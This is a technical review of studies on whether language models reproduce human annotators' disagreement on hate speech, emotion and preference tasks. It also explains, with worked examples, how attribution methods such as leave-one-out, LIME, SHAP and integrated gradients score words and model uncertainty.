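In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Jingwei Ni and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, a model trained on human feedback (people's ratings of its replies) answered directly. In the second, the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The third used a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiable rewards, given for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

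They tested each setting at five model sizes, with and without five worked examples, and with either stated or sampled distributions, for a total of 60 setups. The three tasks were hate speech on Gab, preferences between chatbot replies, and emotion in Reddit comments, split into three yes/no questions. The prompts included the annotators' guidelines and asked the model to consider that annotators might disagree.

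Ni and colleagues used two main measures. The first was the correlation between the variance of the votes and the variance of the prediction. For a share p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. The second was the average gap between the predicted share and the real one. They calculated both measures on 1,000 random texts per dataset, and also calculated the gap on 200 contested texts, where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority.

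Stated shares did better than sampled answers in 95% of comparisons on the correlation and in 98% on the gap for contested texts. But the two methods used different questions. For sampling, the model had to name the label that most annotators would choose, and a model that always gets this right gives the same answer every time, even when annotators split 60 to 40. The result is a good reason to ask for the share directly, but it doesn't show that sampling itself is the problem.

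For stated shares without worked examples, these are the averages over the five datasets and five model sizes:

| | Direct answer | Step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random texts | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Gap, random texts | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Gap, contested texts | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |

Step-by-step prompting helped the models trained on human feedback, especially on contested texts. Across all settings, it brought the stated share closer to the annotators' votes in 70% of comparisons on those texts.

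Ni and colleagues concluded that training with verifiable rewards makes models worse at predicting disagreement, mainly because reasoning models won only 18% of comparisons on contested texts. The results for individual models match this figure only if a win means beating the better of the counterpart's two prompts, which asked for either step-by-step reasoning or a direct answer. Reasoning models won 22% of comparisons against step-by-step prompting alone and about half against direct answers. On random texts, they did slightly better than their counterparts did with either prompt.

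### Testing the explanation

Ni and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for single correct answers makes them worse at representing several defensible ones. They read the models' reasoning about 40 Gab posts on which R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart trained on human feedback, differed most. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's took into account people with different backgrounds. R1's assumption would be reasonable for a dataset with detailed, prescriptive guidelines, but not for one whose annotators were asked for their own views.

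The reasoning is plausible, but the results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model can narrow its gap on contested texts by hedging, whether or not it can tell which texts are contested. The real share on these texts is always between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have a gap of at most 0.167. That is smaller than the average gap for any of the three settings on any dataset.

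R1 seems to make more lopsided predictions than V3. V3's prediction was closer to an even split in 87.5% of the posts that Ni and colleagues examined, which they say helps explain the results. A model that makes more lopsided predictions on every text would do worse on contested texts and better on random ones, where people mostly agree, without being any worse at telling the two apart. This fits the table, including the nearly equal correlations.

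The link to verifiable rewards is weaker still. Only the largest reasoning model, R1, had this training. The other four are smaller, distilled models trained to imitate R1's output. On contested texts without worked examples, R1's average gap was 0.217, almost the same as V3's 0.214 with step-by-step prompting. With examples, R1's gap was smaller than V3's (0.238 against 0.263). The distilled models account for the whole deficit, with gaps of 0.253 without examples and 0.271 with them, compared with 0.211 and 0.232 for their counterparts. One pair of models is too few to establish that verifiable rewards are harmless, but R1 shows no sign of the harm that Ni and colleagues describe.

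Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Ni and colleagues forced the reasoning models to continue by replacing the end of their reasoning with "Wait", the results hardly changed.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by comparing each model before and after it reasoned. They used seven open reasoning models and three sets of sentence-inference questions, with 100 human votes per question. After reasoning, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the token probabilities of the answers and the human votes fell from 0.085 to 0.078 on one set, from 0.134 to 0.121 on another and from 0.102 to 0.087 on the third. The divergence fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

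They then gave each model the reasoning that the others had written. On the first set, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence from the human votes. The model that read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence. The reasoning largely determined which answer came first, while the model's earlier training mostly determined the probabilities of the other answers. Reasoning brought these models slightly closer to the human votes, but it is a poor way to shape the whole distribution.

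*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives another reason to worry about verifiable rewards, reporting wide discussion of a "diversity collapse" in models trained with them. But *SHALA-LLM* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, with the annotators' vote shares as the target, so the choice of reward may matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

Human votes were useful training data in most of Ni and colleagues' tests. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, reached a variance correlation of 0.554 on Gab after training on the vote shares of 2,000 posts, compared with 0.461 for the best prompted model. On chatbot preferences, the best prompted model did better, with 0.230 compared with DeBERTa's 0.020.

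### Emotion labels from four newer models

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues compared whole distributions over 28 emotion categories. They used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, including 500 on which all annotators agreed and 500 on which no two annotators shared a label. Each model answered 40 times per comment, ten at each of four temperatures, and could name several emotions in one answer. For comparison, they used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

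| | Divergence from votes | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The entropy of the prompted models' predictions correlated only weakly with the entropy of the annotators' votes. Alies and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.218, using ensembles trained on majority labels and a reduced version of GoEmotions, although the two studies sampled comments differently.

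RoBERTa's lead may be partly an artefact. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues drew their comments from the full corpus and don't mention excluding those in RoBERTa's training data. RoBERTa also outputs a probability for every emotion, while the other distributions come from counting answers.

Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the prompted models, but this was because it chose "neutral" too often and avoided large errors. Label smoothing similarly brought classifiers' outputs closer to the annotators' votes without identifying the contested texts.

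GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was about the same at a temperature of 0 (0.216) as at 1 (0.209), even though repeated answers at 0 should be almost identical. This is probably because a single answer can contain several emotions, so even identical answers produce a distribution with some entropy. For this model, the signal seems to come from how many emotions it names and hardly at all from changes between answers. Sampling did help Qwen3-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.114 to 0.210.

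The models matched annotators best on emotions with obvious vocabulary. For gratitude, where "thank" is a strong clue, the correlation between the model's rate and the annotators' was 0.63 to 0.76. For realization, which readers have to infer from context, it was 0.06 to 0.18. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues scored each emotion by how closely its name matched the meaning of its comments and how often those comments contained words from an emotion dictionary. Across the 28 categories, this score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models matched people.

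They also tried three corrections that adjust a model's output after it has answered. One was temperature scaling. The other two treat each emotion separately:

- Bias correction subtracts the average amount by which the model overuses each emotion.
- Isotonic regression learns a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the annotators' rate. The curve can bend but never fall, so a higher model rate never becomes a lower corrected one.

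Isotonic regression worked best for three of the four models. It reduced the divergence from 0.558 to 0.491 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.587 to 0.518 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.584 to 0.500 for Llama, and it also improved the entropy correlations. For Qwen3-8B, it increased the divergence to 0.471, and temperature scaling barely improved it (0.449). All three corrections need a set of texts with human votes, so they reduce the need for annotators but still require some.

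Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on the task, not larger models. Their experiment can't rule out that larger models would help, because it included only two 8-billion-parameter models and two from their developers' cheaper ranges.

### Asking for several perspectives

A prompt can also tell the model that people disagree. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to consider different perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants when judging tweets about Brexit. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hate speech, offensive language and abuse of chatbots. The models had to produce a single label, a list of individual votes or a probability for each class. For single labels, Muscato and colleagues read the label distribution from the model's token probabilities.

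Muscato's thesis proposal gives detailed results for single labels. The table shows how far DeepSeek-7B diverged from the annotators' votes when its prompt had no worked examples. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to act as an expert.

| | Standard | Several perspectives | Standard, as expert | Several perspectives, as expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
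| Offensive language | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Abuse | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Asking for several perspectives produced two large improvements and two small ones, and made results worse in two cases. The large improvement on hate speech started from a poor baseline, since the standard prompt's accuracy and F1 score are exactly those of a model that labels every tweet harmless. Muscato's summary lists a divergence of 0.14 on abuse for the new prompt, but in the detailed results that is the standard prompt's score.

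When the prompt included worked examples, the new instruction changed the divergence by at most 0.05 on hate speech and offensive language. For abuse, the figures with examples are identical to those without but are listed under different models, so one set is probably a copying error.

The models matched the votes best when asked for a single label. When asked for individual votes or probabilities, they tended to produce what Muscato calls "monolithic and bimodal preferences", which showed little of the finer splits among annotators. Ni and colleagues had success with stated shares, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared stated shares with repeated answers, not token probabilities, and used mostly larger models.

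Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, extended the work to sexism in Arabic and irony in Italian. On these two tasks, stated probabilities gave the best results without examples, with divergences of 0.25 and 0.13. They report that the multi-perspective prompt beats the standard one with and without examples, whereas the 2025 paper emphasised that prompt's failures with examples. The 2026 comparison covers only the best configuration for each dataset, which favours whichever prompt has more variants.

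### Evidence from newer and larger models

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 13 language models. In the studies with more reliable annotators, the models' average agreement with a held-out human annotator was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper attributes much of the disagreement between models and people to ambiguity in the texts or instructions. This is reasonable, but the lower agreement on ambiguous texts doesn't show that the models were less certain about them. If people split 60 to 40 on a text, even a model that always picks the majority label will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time, however confident it is.

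Kulmizev and colleagues compared the spread of models' labels with human disagreement and found a partial match that varied by model (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026).

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models. Muscato and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ni and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, R1 and smaller models from the same period. The emotion study is more recent, but it didn't include the most capable models from the developers it covered. The leading models of late 2026 could do better, though size alone is only a weak reason to expect it. In Ni and colleagues' tests, larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of settings, but they came closer to annotators' votes on contested texts in only 57%.

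## How do attribution methods score the words of a text?

Imagine a classifier that gives "love you, idiot" a 0.55 probability of being offensive. To explain this number, we can also run the classifier on parts of the message:

| Text | Probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|
| "love you, idiot" | 0.55 |
| "idiot" | 0.90 |
| "love you" | 0.05 |
| (empty) | 0.10 |

"Idiot" raises the probability and "love you" lowers it, but their exact scores depend on the attribution method. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, gives "idiot" +0.50 and "love you" −0.35. Shapley values, which the popular method SHAP estimates, are +0.65 and −0.20. Both sets of scores are correct because the two methods measure different things.

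Muscato and colleagues used SHAP, LIME, a layer version of integrated gradients, layer conductance and attention scores to explain some of their models' least confident predictions. None of these methods measures a word's importance in general, so we need to know what each one calculates before comparing their results.

### The number, the reference and the removal

Anyone who uses an attribution method must choose which number to explain, what to compare the text with, and how to remove a word. Software often makes these choices by default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and conclude that none is free of such choices.

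Attribution methods often explain the probability of one label, but they can also explain a logit, the raw score that a classifier computes before converting its scores to probabilities. With two labels, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The choice affects the words' scores. Adding "love you" to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.05, while adding "idiot" raises it by 0.80, so "love you" has 6% of the effect of "idiot". In log-odds, the changes are −0.75 and +4.39, which makes it 17%. The percentages differ because a probability near 0 can fall only slightly further, while log-odds have no lower limit.

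With three labels, such as hate speech, offensive and normal, we could explain the difference between the logits of "hate speech" and "offensive". A word that raises both logits equally would then get a score of 0. We can also explain the entropy of the output, as Watson and colleagues do, so that the scores explain the model's uncertainty.

The reference, or baseline, is the input that stands for "no information". Our classifier's output is 0.45 higher for the text than for the empty text, so 0.45 is the amount to divide between the words. A different reference gives a different amount. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe a classifier that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. If we use "I am straight" as the reference, the one word that changed gets the whole difference of 0.83.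 With an empty reference, "I" and "am" could get scores too.

Researchers don't agree on what a model should output for a good reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who invented integrated gradients, recommend a reference with an output near 0, so that the scores roughly add up to the text's output. Liu and Avci describe the reference as an input that makes the model as unsure as possible. With two labels, that means an output near 0.5, and the scores for "love you, idiot" would then add up to only 0.05. This choice seems especially important for uncertain texts. A reference near 0 helps to explain why the probability is as high as 0.55, while a reference near 0.5 helps to explain why the text shifts the output so little from 0.5.

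Finally, we have to choose how to handle a missing word. We can delete it, replace it with a special mask token, set its internal representation to zero, or fill the gap with other plausible words and average the classifier's outputs. The value function is the rule that gives an output for every subset of the words. In our example, it is the table above, which uses deletion.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and records the change:

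score of a word = f(text) − f(text without the word)

Here f is the classifier's output. If we treat "love you" as a single unit, "idiot" gets 0.55 − 0.05 = +0.50 and "love you" gets 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. Each score is the exact effect of one edit, but the scores need not add up to the difference in f between the full text and the empty text. Here they sum to 0.15, while that difference is 0.45. The method needs only n extra runs of the classifier for a text of n words.

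*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to sentiment models with a different explained number. It measured the relative change in the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, of the correct label. If "offensive" is correct for our message, "idiot" gets +4.0 and "love you" gets −0.82. "Idiot" is now almost five times as important as "love you", compared with 1.4 times before, although the classifier and the deletions are the same. (The formula that *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives for this method would reverse both signs. The signs here follow the scores in the 2016 paper, which are negative when deleting a word improves the prediction.)

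Some of the negative scores in the 2016 paper seem to come from words that a model misinterpreted. For example, "n't" scored −0.80 in the positive sentence "is n't it great ?" because deleting it improved a model's prediction. The model had apparently treated "n't" as a sign of negative sentiment even in a rhetorical question.

Leave-one-out fails when either of two words is enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a message contains two insults, and the probability of "offensive" is 0.95 with either or both of them and 0.10 with neither. Deleting one insult leaves the probability at 0.95, so each gets a score of 0, even though deleting both would lower the probability by 0.85.

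### LIME

LIME removes several words at once, which lets it detect such cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to approximate any classifier near one text with a simple formula. The procedure is:

1. Make many variants of the text by deleting random sets of words, and run the classifier on each.
2. Weight each variant by its similarity to the original. The weight is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original (cosine distance for text) and σ sets how quickly the weights fall.
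3. Fit a linear formula, g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where each z is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises the weighted squared difference between g and the classifier's output.
4. Report the coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on as the scores. A limit on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

Our message has only four variants, so we can do the fit by hand. If the full message has a weight of 1, each part has 1/2 and the empty text has 1/4, the best formula is

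g = 0.233 + 0.60 × "idiot" − 0.25 × "love you"

This formula is only approximate. It gives the full message 0.583 instead of 0.55, and it gives "love you" alone −0.017, which cannot be a probability. No formula of this kind could fit all four outputs, because "idiot" raises the probability by 0.80 on its own but by only 0.50 next to "love you".

LIME's scores also depend on the weights. With equal weights for all four variants, the scores would be +0.65 and −0.20, the same as the Shapley values. As the user lowers σ, the shorter variants count for less and the scores approach +0.50 and −0.35, the same as leave-one-out.

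LIME's formula is only the best fit for the chosen weights and sampled variants. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the user the result.

A rough approximation can still expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

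### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To apply them to a text, we start with the empty text, add the words one at a time in some order, and record how much each addition changes the output. We then average the changes over all possible orders. With two units there are only two orders:

| Order | Change from "idiot" | Change from "love you" |
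|---|---|---|
| "idiot" first | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 | 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35 |
| "love you" first | 0.55 − 0.05 = +0.50 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 |
| Average | +0.65 | −0.20 |

The scores always add up to the difference between the full message and the empty text, here 0.45, because the changes within each order add up to that difference.

For n words, the general formula for the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

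The sum covers every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the value function. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

As Sarpong and Commey point out, leave-one-out uses only one term of this sum, the one where all the other words are present. The two methods therefore treat the interaction between "idiot" and "love you" differently. Added alone to the empty text, "idiot" changes the probability by +0.80 and "love you" by −0.05, which together would put the full message at 0.85. The actual output is 0.55, so the interaction contributes −0.30. Leave-one-out assigns the full −0.30 to each unit, since deleting either one removes the interaction, while Shapley values assign half of it to each.

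Which scores to use depends on the question. If a user wants to know how deleting "idiot" before sending the message would change the probability, the answer is the leave-one-out score, a fall of 0.50. The word's Shapley value, 0.65, doesn't match the effect of any single deletion. To explain how the two parts together moved the classifier from 0.10 to 0.55, we need Shapley values, because they add up to the whole change, while the leave-one-out scores leave 0.30 unaccounted for. Shapley values also solve the problem of the two redundant insults, each of which would get +0.425 instead of 0.

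Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that LIME, Shapley values and several other methods all produce a formula of the same additive type. Once the value function is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores of this type with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the reference output add up to the model's output.
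- Missingness: a word that is absent from the text gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other words, the word's score does not fall.

Calculating the scores exactly is expensive, because a text of 20 words has 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by fitting a linear formula to a sample of the subsets, as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approach the Shapley values. A subset with k of the n words gets the weight

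(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With four words, the weight is 0.25 for subsets of one or three words and 0.125 for subsets of two. It is infinite for the empty and full texts, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME gives high weights only to variants close to the full text, and Lundberg and Lee note that its weights are heuristic and generally do not produce Shapley values.

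The three properties don't specify what it means for a word to be missing. SHAP's definition averages the model's output over inputs that contain the known words, so a missing word takes values that are likely given the others. In practice, people usually assume that the words are independent or replace missing words with a fixed reference. Sarpong and Commey cite work that found four different "Shapley values" in use, which disagreed even on simple examples. A report of SHAP scores therefore needs to name the value function, so that readers know how missing words were handled.

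### Integrated gradients

A neural network represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. This makes it possible to fade a word in gradually instead of adding or deleting it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this to define integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the output's sensitivity to each number along the way:

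IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual text. The derivative in the brackets is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the i-th number. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

Using only the gradient at the actual text would be simpler, but it misses words whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Following the whole path from x = 0 to x = 1 recovers the full rise of 0.993, while the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Similarly, if a classifier is already almost certain that a message is offensive, a small change in "idiot" may barely affect its output, even if that word is the reason for its certainty.

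To apply integrated gradients to "love you, idiot", we need to know how the classifier treats half-faded words. Let a and b be the strengths of "idiot" and "love you", from 0 to 1. One formula that matches all four outputs is

f = 0.10 + 0.80a − 0.05b − 0.30ab

On the straight path, both strengths equal α. The gradient for "idiot" is 0.80 − 0.30α, which averages +0.65, and the gradient for "love you" is −0.05 − 0.30α, which averages −0.20. These averages are again the Shapley values. If the last term were −0.30a²b, the four outputs would stay the same, but the scores would become +0.60 and −0.15. Integrated gradients depends on the network's behaviour between real texts, so two classifiers that give the same outputs for the message and all of its parts can get different scores.

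Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example of how integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values. In their example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

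The main guarantee of integrated gradients is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the reference. The method also gives a score of 0 to any input that doesn't affect the output, and the same scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method of its type that also treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

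Completeness can also be used to check whether the software took enough steps. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and with too few, the scores don't add up to the correct total. For the first formula above, the correct total is 0.45, and the scores add up to 0.42 with 10 steps and 0.447 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, although a translation model needed up to 1,000.

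For text, they recommend a reference in which every embedding is zero. No real text has such embeddings, but zero is a natural limit because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four references on a version of RoBERTa that scores how goal-directed a text is: zeros, the mask token, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the average embedding. In tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring words, the mask token did significantly worse than the others, which performed about equally. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros, mainly because the model's output for that reference was generally closest to 0.

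The method can also help repair a classifier. In the example from Liu and Avci, integrated gradients gave most of the toxicity score of "I am gay" to the word "gay". They retrained the classifier with a penalty for giving identity terms any attribution score other than 0. The predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as for "I am straight" (0.144), with no loss of accuracy on the original data.

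### The layer version

Text enters a language model as a list of token numbers, and a point halfway between two token numbers is meaningless. Layer integrated gradients avoids this problem by calculating the gradients at a chosen layer inside the network. If this is the embedding layer, the result is the method just described. The calculation uses the gradients at one layer at a time, although Muscato and colleagues describe layer integrated gradients as integrating the model's output across different layers.

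Scores computed at a deeper layer still add up to the total difference, as long as all the information about the text passes through that layer. But they are harder to interpret, because the network has already mixed information between positions. A high score at the position of "idiot" may partly reflect "love you".

### What attention weights and layer conductance measure

Attention weights show how strongly a language model draws on each token when it updates its representation of another token. They are easy to extract because the model already computes them, but they don't score tokens for a particular output. The weights are the same whether we want to explain "offensive" or "inoffensive". They are also never negative, so they can't show that "love you" lowers the probability of "offensive".

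Information also reaches the output by routes other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about an older type of network with a separate memory. It also applies to current models, which carry each token's representation forward alongside the attention step. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that very different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions. Other researchers still regard attention as one plausible explanation among several. A method called "attention rollout" combines the attention weights of all layers into a single map.

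Layer conductance scores the hidden units of a network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines a unit's conductance as the integrated-gradients attribution that flows through it. If we fade in "love you, idiot" from the reference, conductance shows how much of the 0.45 passes through each unit of a layer, and these shares add up to 0.45. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is the same as applying path-based integrated gradients to the hidden layer, which makes conductance easier to compute. Conductance can show where in the network a prediction forms, but it scores units rather than words, and a unit may respond to many different words.

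### Tokens are not always words

Language models often split words into several tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues give the example of "unmotivated", which RoBERTa's tokenizer splits into three. They add the tokens' scores to get one score for each word. This works well for integrated gradients because the text's total score stays the same.

With Shapley values, adding up the scores of a word's pieces is not the same as scoring the whole word, because each piece counts as a separate player. The same problem arises when we split a phrase into words. If we score "love" and "you" separately, and neither has any effect without the other, "idiot" gets +0.70 instead of +0.65, and "love" and "you" get −0.125 each. The total is still 0.45, but three players now share the interaction of −0.30, so "idiot" gets a third of it instead of half. The scores change even though the classifier and the message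 stay the same, so comparisons between methods are only fair if the methods score the same units.

### Negation and other interactions

A list of word scores can't show effects that come from a combination of words, most commonly negation. Aghababaei and colleagues found that in a sentence containing "not lazy", "not" received most of the score, although the meaning comes from the two words together. They used a grammar parser to link each negation to the word it modifies, and displayed each pair with the sum of its two scores.

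For readability, they also displayed a word's score as zero if it had the opposite sign to the text's overall score. For "love you, idiot", this would erase the −0.20 for "love you" and leave "idiot" as the only visible cause. This would hide the conflict that makes the message interesting, so the change is a poor choice for contested texts.

Sarpong and Commey describe another option, the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley values by also scoring groups of words. For our message, it would give +0.80 to "idiot", −0.05 to "love you" and −0.30 to the pair. These scores also add up to 0.45, and they show that "love you" has little effect on its own and mainly softens the insult. The drawback is the number of scores, since a text of 20 words has 190 pairs.

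### Inputs the model never saw in training

Removing words often produces texts unlike anything in the training data. "Idiot" is a plausible message by itself, but random deletions from a long sentence mostly leave ungrammatical fragments. A classifier still gives each fragment a probability, and the word scores depend on these probabilities even if the probabilities are little better than guesses.

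Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort Shapley values, which rely on many such combinations. Their own method could be distorted too, because the points between a zero embedding and "idiot" don't correspond to any word. A variant called discretized integrated gradients uses points closer to real words. Aghababaei and colleagues did not test it, because it requires a lot of computation and earlier work had found no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

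They tested a sequential variant, which fades in one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. By completeness, the word's score must then equal the difference between the outputs with and without it. Apart from rounding errors and any later rescaling, this is a leave-one-out score. Ordinary leave-one-out would give the same score with one extra model run per word, while the sequential variant took at least ten times as long as standard integrated gradients.

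A more natural way to remove a word is to replace it with words that fit the context. A language model might complete "love you, …" with "mum", "babe" or "loser". Suppose nine out of ten completions have a 0.05 probability of being offensive and the tenth has 0.65. The average is 0.11, so the leave-one-out score for "idiot" would be 0.55 − 0.11 = +0.44 instead of +0.50. This score compares the message with a typical message that starts with "love you" instead of a shortened one, so it also depends on which completions the language model produces.

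Filling gaps with likely words can also give credit to words that don't affect the classifier directly. Suppose a classifier for gratitude responds to "thank" but not to "you". If we remove "thank" from "thank you" and let a language model fill the gap, it will often put "thank" back, because "you" makes it likely. "You" would then get a positive Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Some prefer to replace missing features without regard to the remaining ones, which shows what the model itself responds to. Others object that this tests the model on inputs that never occur. Ignoring the context seems the better default for finding the words that make a classifier uncertain, provided that the fragments are not too strange for the classifier to handle.

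## How can an attribution explain uncertainty instead of a label?

The scores in the last section explain why a classifier gives "love you, idiot" a 0.55 probability of being offensive, but they don't directly explain why the classifier is unsure. A word that pushes a classifier towards a label can make it more or less certain. Adding "idiot" to an empty text raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, which flips the predicted label but leaves the uncertainty unchanged, at an entropy of 0.469 bits.

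Watson and colleagues give an example of the reverse, with two inputs that affect a numerical outcome. One determines its average, and the other determines only how widely it varies around that average. Ordinary Shapley values give the first input all the credit, although the second makes some predictions less reliable than others.

### Words that count against the predicted label

The simplest solution is to reuse ordinary attribution scores. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) proposed that words with negative scores for the predicted label explain the model's uncertainty, and called them "uncertain words". In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labelled a film review positive with 69% confidence. The words with the most negative scores were "dreadful" and "hard", and deleting both raised the confidence to 93%.

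They tested the idea with BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, and US senators' tweets as Democratic or Republican. They first used temperature scaling to bring the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. They then scored the words of 1,000 texts per task, once with leave-one-out and once with Shapley values estimated from 200 random subsets. Deleting the lowest-scoring words (ten from each review, five from each comment or tweet) raised the average confidence. The increase was generally larger when the words were chosen with Shapley values than with leave-one-out.

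This test is close to circular. Leave-one-out selects words whose deletion raises confidence, and the test then deletes those words and checks whether confidence rises. The result shows that the effects of single deletions persist when several words are deleted at once, but it is weak evidence that these words explain the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also compared the shortened texts only with the originals, not with texts with the same number of randomly chosen words removed. That baseline would be useful because, as they mention, Feng and others observed in 2018 that confidence can rise as words are removed.

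Many of the uncertain words were evidence for the label the model didn't predict, such as "great" when it predicted negative and "bad" when it predicted positive. Negations such as "not" and "no" were also prominent among RoBERTa's uncertain words for film reviews, and Chen and colleagues suggest that models may not use negations for predictions even though negations make them uncertain. Their longer word lists don't fully support this, since "no" and "nothing" are among the ten words that most strongly supported the same model's negative predictions. A more typical case is a mixed review that begins "Not the best of the Lone Star series, but it moves along quickly". RoBERTa classified it as positive with 51% confidence, and deleting two words raised this to 86%.

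A rise in confidence is not always an improvement. RoBERTa labelled a comment that opens with "You are so full of shit" as nontoxic with 71% confidence, and deleting two uncertain words raised this to 94%. Most readers would probably reject that label, so the deleted words may have given the model a good reason to be unsure.

Chen and colleagues also showed explanations to crowd workers, 71% of whom wanted to see uncertain words in addition to the words that supported the label. The workers also seemed to understand the uncertain words better, since they were more accurate on them in nine of 12 comparisons, but the two questions were not equally hard. For the supporting words, workers had to guess which label the model had chosen. For the uncertain words, they had to guess whether deleting them would raise the model's confidence. The answer to the second question was almost always yes because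 of how the words had been selected, so the workers' accuracy of 60 to 90% on it is not very impressive. The 71% is better evidence, but it shows only that people want such explanations.

The method has a larger problem with texts like "love you, idiot", which the classifier labels "offensive" with a confidence of 0.55. The method counts only "love you" as a source of uncertainty, because deleting it raises that confidence to 0.90. But deleting "idiot" would make the classifier even more certain, with a confidence of 0.95 in "inoffensive". The method does not detect this because it measures only the probability of the original label.

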